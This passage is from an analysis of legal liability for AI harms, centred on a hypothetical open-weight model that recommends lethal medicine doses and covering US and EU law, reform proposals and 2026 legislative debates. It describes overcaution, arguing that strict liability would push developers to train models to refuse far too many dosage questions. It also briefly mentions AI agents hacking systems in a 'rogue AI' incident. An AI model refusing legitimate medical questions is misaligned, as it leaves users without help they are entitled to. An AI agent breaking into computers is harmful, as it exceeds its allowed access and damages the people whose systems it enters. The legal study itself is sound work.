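Ramakrishnan also considers a university that retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. If careless retraining leads to a wrong diagnosis, he doubts that any court would hold the original developer liable, unless the developer had reason to distrust the university. He compares the developer to the maker of a non-defective component. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), the California Supreme Court refused to hold component makers liable for defects in products that others had built with their parts, partly because the component makers could not insure against every danger in those products.

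This protects a developer only if the original model was sound. The original M already gave dangerous doses, so its developer is not protected, just as a company that supplied a cracked valve would not be.

Under the EU's 2024 directive, a person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, also counts as a manufacturer. That person escapes liability by proving that the defect relates to a part the modification did not affect. This defence suits a mechanic who replaces a bicycle's motor before its brakes fail, but it is a poor fit for someone who retrains a model, because retraining can change weights throughout the file.

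### Dividing Ben's loss

Ben took a dangerous dose in May 2032 on the advice of a derivative of M. Suppose he used the derivative through an app that a third company, the deployer, sold to people with long-term illnesses, and that all three companies acted commercially. Who pays depends first on where the bad advice came from.

| Source of the dangerous dose | M's developer | Firm that made the derivative | Deployer |
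|---|---|---|---|
| M itself, and retraining left it in place | US: liable if careless. EU: liable | US: liable if it should have found the fault. EU: liable as a manufacturer | US: liable if it should have found the fault. EU: liable as the app's manufacturer |
| The firm's retraining | Normally not liable | US: liable if careless. EU: liable | Same as above |
| The deployer's own instructions to the model | Normally not liable | Normally not liable | US: liable if careless. EU: liable |

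The first row fits the facts of M best. The developer would argue that the firm had the weights, chose to build on them and could have tested the doses. The firm would reply that by January 2030 the developer had known about the fault for more than two years. The outcome should depend largely on what the developer told people. If it had replaced its download page with a clear warning, the firm would have been careless to miss it, and a jury might put 50% of the blame on the firm, 35% on the deployer and 15% on the developer. If the developer had deleted the page without explanation, its share might reasonably rise to 40%.

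The deployer should bear a substantial share of the liability either way. It knew that its customers were ill, and it could have blocked questions about doses or had a pharmacist review the answers.

These percentages matter most when some defendants cannot pay. Suppose Ben loses $1 million, including $400,000 in medical costs, and both the firm and the deployer are bankrupt. Illinois makes every liable defendant responsible for all the medical costs, but a defendant with less than 25% of the blame owes only its own share of the rest. With 15% of the blame, the developer would pay $400,000 plus $90,000, and Ben would not recover the other $510,000. With 40%, it would pay the full $1 million.

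Under the EU directive, Ben could recover full compensation from any liable company, whatever its share of the blame, and that company could then seek contributions from the others. The companies therefore bear the risk that one of them is bankrupt, while in Illinois the victim bears some of it.

### Proving which model did it

Ben's task is easier than most because the deployer probably kept records. Someone who runs a model on a home computer may have none, and a criminal has good reason to destroy them. The developer has no logs from downloaded copies either.

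Some invented figures illustrate Ramakrishnan's argument that this rewards the riskier kind of release. Suppose a model would cause $10 million of harm if its developer hosted it, and logs would let victims prove their case for 80% of that sum. Publishing the weights would cause $20 million of harm, because nobody could block misuse, but victims could prove their case for only 20% of it. The developer would pay $8 million for the hosted release and $4 million for the open one.

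Under negligence law, the risk that a jury will find the release careless gives developers a reason not to release weights. Ramakrishnan points out that strict liability gives them no such reason. But this risk arises only in cases that reach a jury, and a victim who cannot identify the model has nobody to sue, so negligence law only partly offsets the incentive to release.

#### Help from the courts

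A claimant must also show that the developer's carelessness, and not just its model, caused the injury. If the developer skipped a test, for example, the claimant must show that the test would have found the fault. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues that plaintiffs will often be unable to show this, because nobody can trace a bad answer back through a model's weights.

Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the rules of proof when a defendant was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a patient developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital told her to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. A federal appeals court held that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a judge or jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. Ana could use this reasoning once she had shown that M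 gave her the dose, but it would not help her prove that the model was M.

California lets some victims recover damages even when they cannot identify the manufacturer. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff's mother had taken a pregnancy drug that many companies sold, and nobody could tell whose pills she had bought. The state's supreme court allowed the plaintiff to recover from each company in proportion to its market share. This rule would be hard to apply to AI because the companies in *Sindell* all sold the same compound, while models differ and some would not give the harmful answer. Market share would also be hard to estimate, because download counts are a poor measure of how much people use each model.

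Those differences can also help a victim. An expert could ask the popular models of the time Ana's question, and if only M and its derivatives recommended the dose she took, that would be strong evidence. This test is easier with open weights, because anyone can still run the original file, while the developer of a hosted model may have retired the version that gave the answer. The test would still not be conclusive, because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and several models may have learned the same mistake.

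In the EU, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant presents a plausible case, and will presume a defect if the company does not comply. Such an order could produce a deployer's logs or the results of M's safety tests, but not records that no one kept. Legislators could cheaply fill part of that gap by requiring companies to record which model and version produced each answer. That would help people like Ben, but not the victims of a criminal running M at home.

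### Public nuisance and liability without end

A state government may be able to sue for public nuisance without showing which model hurt which person. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as the use of a road or river. Governments usually bring these claims, and a court can order the defendant to pay for removing the danger. Time limits often do not apply while the danger continues, so public nuisance is the closest American law comes to making a manufacturer liable for as long as its product is in use.

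Courts have disagreed about extending public nuisance to products that left the maker's hands long ago.

| Case | What the court decided | Consequence for released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island, lead paint (2008) | The makers did not control the product when it did harm, so they were not liable | Developers would normally escape |
| California, lead paint (2017) | Makers that knowingly promoted a dangerous use had to fund a clean-up | Developers that promoted a use they knew to be dangerous could have to pay |
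| Oklahoma, opioids (2021) | Nuisance law does not cover making and selling lawful products | Developers would escape |

#### Rhode Island

In *State v. Lead Industries Association*, Rhode Island sued companies that had made lead pigment for house paint, which poisons children who swallow its flakes or dust. A jury found three companies liable in 2006. The state's supreme court overturned the verdict two years later, partly because the companies no longer controlled the pigment when it harmed the children. It also held that the state had not alleged interference with a public right, since many private injuries do not together amount to one.

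Both reasons would protect M's developer, which had no control over the copies by 2028 and whose model hurt people one at a time. If criminals used a released model to shut down a city's water supply, the interference with a public right would be much clearer, but the control requirement would still block the claim. The developer of a hosted model could not use that defence, because it controls the model whenever the model answers. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* mentions a dozen suits against OpenAI, with allegations ranging from wrongful death to a "dangerous public nuisance". The Rhode Island rule would thus favour publishing weights, much as the problem of proof does.

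#### California

Ten California cities and counties brought a similar case, *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products*. The state's Court of Appeal upheld an order that three companies pay into a fund for finding and removing lead paint in homes. The companies were liable, even though they had lost control of the paint long before, because they or businesses they had taken over had promoted lead paint for indoor use while knowing that it endangered children. The court limited the fund to homes built before 1951 because the evidence did not show such promotion after 1950. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

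Under this rule, a developer that advertised its model for medical advice after learning that it recommended lethal doses could have to pay for the consequences. M's developer stopped supplying the file after 30 days, so its exposure would be small. Courts would also have to decide what a clean-up fund could pay for, since it could not remove M from other people's computers. It could pay to test popular derivatives, notify clinics and help them switch to a safe model.

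#### Oklahoma

In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million towards one year of the state's response to opioid addiction. The Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed the order in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson*, reasoning in part that a manufacturer generally has no control over its product after sale. The court also reasoned that a manufacturer could be liable for its products forever, because under an Oklahoma statute no lapse of time makes a public nuisance lawful.

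That worry is greater for weights than for pills because people can copy a file without limit, while a pill can be swallowed only once. But the California court showed that liability need not last forever. It based the companies' payments on what they had promoted and when, and ordered them to pay into a fund with a defined task. A court that applied the same limits to M's developer would not have to supervise it for decades.

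### Proposals for changing the rules

#### Strict liability

Weil wants courts to treat developing the most advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite. A company that blasts is liable for the damage it causes even if it was careful. One of his arguments is that some AI failures come from behaviour nobody can yet predict or prevent, so a plaintiff suing for negligence could not identify a precaution the developer failed to take.

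Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model with such a danger can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use.

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) proposes making the hosting provider and the user each liable for the whole loss. He argues that this would spare juries from having to interpret cutting-edge research on what counts as reasonable care. He concedes that the ultrahazardous-activity doctrine has traditionally covered physical harm, not financial loss or stolen data. With open weights, someone who runs M at home has no hosting provider, so Porcaro's rule would leave only the user liable, and the user may also be the victim.

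Strict liability could make useful models worse. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer that had to pay whenever someone used its model's medicine dosage information for self-harm would train the model to refuse far too many questions about doses. Weil replies that governments should subsidise the benefits of AI directly. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work, because even a heavily subsidised developer would save money by refusing each risky question. Only subsidies for particular answers would help, and no government is likely to administer those. The law professor Ryan Calo, also quoted in Axios, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability if they see AI as socially useful.

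Bankruptcy is another problem. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe, and gives the cost and effect of three levels of precaution. The last two columns follow from his figures.

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost if always liable | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
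| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive precautions are best for society, but the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion, so under strict liability the basic ones are cheapest for it. Negligence gives a better result if juries would accept the advanced precautions as reasonable care. The developer would then spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is less than the $60 million it could expect to pay with the basic ones. But if juries would accept only the comprehensive precautions, the developer would still save money by choosing the basic ones and risking bankruptcy.

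#### Negligence with outside regulation

Ramakrishnan accepts that neither rule can control the risk of harm greater than the company could pay for. A developer already facing ruinous claims may take bigger risks to stay in business. He would keep negligence as the main rule for compensation and rely on his proposed outside checks on developers to prevent the largest harms.

His own account suggests a weakness in that plan. He notes that former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the best independent testing groups, and that those groups depend on the companies for access to their models. Inspectors with those ties may be reluctant to criticise the companies. A legal right of access would remove much of the dependence. Open weights also help, since outsiders can test them without permission, but by then it is too late to stop the release, so inspectors would need access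 before publication.

Ramakrishnan also lists penalties that legislatures could add. A developer that had to compensate a victim could owe extra damages if it had failed to look for the harm or disclose it. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable if the company had never hired independent investigators. The first penalty would fit the case of M's developer well, because it would make not knowing about the doses more expensive than finding out. He does not expect such penalties to be enough without regulation.

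#### Liability that follows control

In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source website software Drupal, argues that each party should answer for the choices it controlled. Developers control training, testing and release. Repositories such as Hugging Face control what they display about a model's origin and which security checks they run. Product builders control what data and tools a model can reach, and users control whether they deliberately misuse it. Buytaert compares this to drink-driving cases, in which many American states can hold both the driver and the bar liable if the bar served the driver while they were visibly drunk.

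Publishing weights gives up control over them, so a careless version of this rule would let a developer escape liability by making its model impossible to recall. The Rhode Island decision has that effect. Buytaert's version mostly avoids the problem because it counts the release as a choice the developer controlled. He acknowledges that publishing a very dangerous model could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control. He would let governments block a release only on clear evidence that it would make catastrophe much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

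For Ben, this approach gives much the same result as the division above. It is less useful for deciding how much each party owes, because each of three companies may have controlled something that could have prevented the injury.

#### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield AI developers from some civil claims when professionals such as doctors use their models, if the developers publicly document how the models work and where they fail. A similar safe harbour for open weights could protect universities and small developers that cannot afford years of litigation over what other people do with their models.

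Injured people bear the cost of such protection, though they did not agree to subsidise open research. It could also discourage developers from doing more than the statute requires. Supporters can reply that, instead of granting a one-time exemption, legislators could make a safe harbour depend on testing before release, a working address for reports, prompt warnings and corrected versions. M's developer would lose its protection if it learned of the lethal doses and kept quiet. These conditions would give developers a reason to look for faults after release. A safe harbour should not cover a developer that published a model despite knowing of a serious danger.

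#### Insurance and compensation funds

Compulsory insurance addresses the bankruptcy problem. In Ramakrishnan's example, full cover for a $200 billion catastrophe would cost at least $2 billion with basic precautions and $200 million with comprehensive ones, so the developer would choose comprehensive precautions. Weil has also proposed requiring insurance for advanced AI. But no insurer would write a $200 billion policy, or could price it without a history of claims. The American nuclear industry has a partial solution. Reactor operators must each buy about $500 million of private cover, and contribute to a shared pool if an accident at any reactor costs more.

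Open weights are harder to insure than reactors, because an insurer cannot inspect copies that other people hold, and those copies would still exist if it refused to renew the policy. One solution would be for the developer to pay a single premium at release that covers all later claims, perhaps for the ten years that the EU directive normally allows. The developer would then face the cost while it could still decide not to publish. Universities and hobbyists would need an exemption for models with modest capabilities.

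A compensation fund would help people who know that an AI system hurt them but cannot identify the model. EU countries already have bodies that compensate victims of hit-and-run drivers. Ramakrishnan sees a case for government compensation if AI greatly disrupts the economy, but he questions why a scheme should cover only injuries from AI. He regards it as a radical reform that belongs with wider economic changes. Careful developers would also pay for the careless ones. A fund limited to unidentifiable models would be a much smaller reform, and it would barely weaken deterrence because those victims cannot sue anyone now. If developers of open weights paid a higher levy, the fund would also offset some of the advantage they get from the missing logs.

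### Congress and the European Parliament in late 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 brought AI liability to the attention of lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic. In the United States, several competing proposals followed in September and October:

- In mid-September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)).
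- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).
- On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, presented the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

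Hawley also wants AI developers to face product liability standards, according to Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026). He chaired a Senate hearing on rogue AI on 30 September, and his position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). An earlier Senate bill, the AI-LEAD Act of 2025, would let people sue AI developers in federal court under rules based on product liability.

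All of these were still proposals in early October. Any that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Two details would matter most for released weights. The first is whether a "developer" liable for hacking includes a company whose model a stranger downloaded and turned into an agent. If it does, the bill could discourage open releases much more than hosted ones. The second is how far a federal law would override state law. If the federal law displaced state negligence claims along with state AI statutes, Ana could lose her most reliable claim and gain only a duty that the government might enforce.

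European lawmakers disagree over whether to revive the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025. Stanciuc reports that Socialist and Green members called for a new AI liability law at a European Parliament debate in October. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover testing and development as well as finished products. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

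Kokalari's answer is incomplete, because the AI Act lets regulators fine companies but does not give victims compensation. The new product liability directive gives compensation, but only to individuals and only for certain kinds of damage. If an AI agent broke into a European company's computers, the company would still have to rely on national fault law. Kokalari's side has a better argument on timing, since the directive does not apply yet and courts have not yet used it.

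The division does not follow party lines exactly. In an interview with Jahangir, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute included Axel Voss, a centre-right German MEP, among those who see gaps in the law. But only the Commission can formally propose EU legislation, and technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in October that the AI Act was sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents, so a new liability law was not close.
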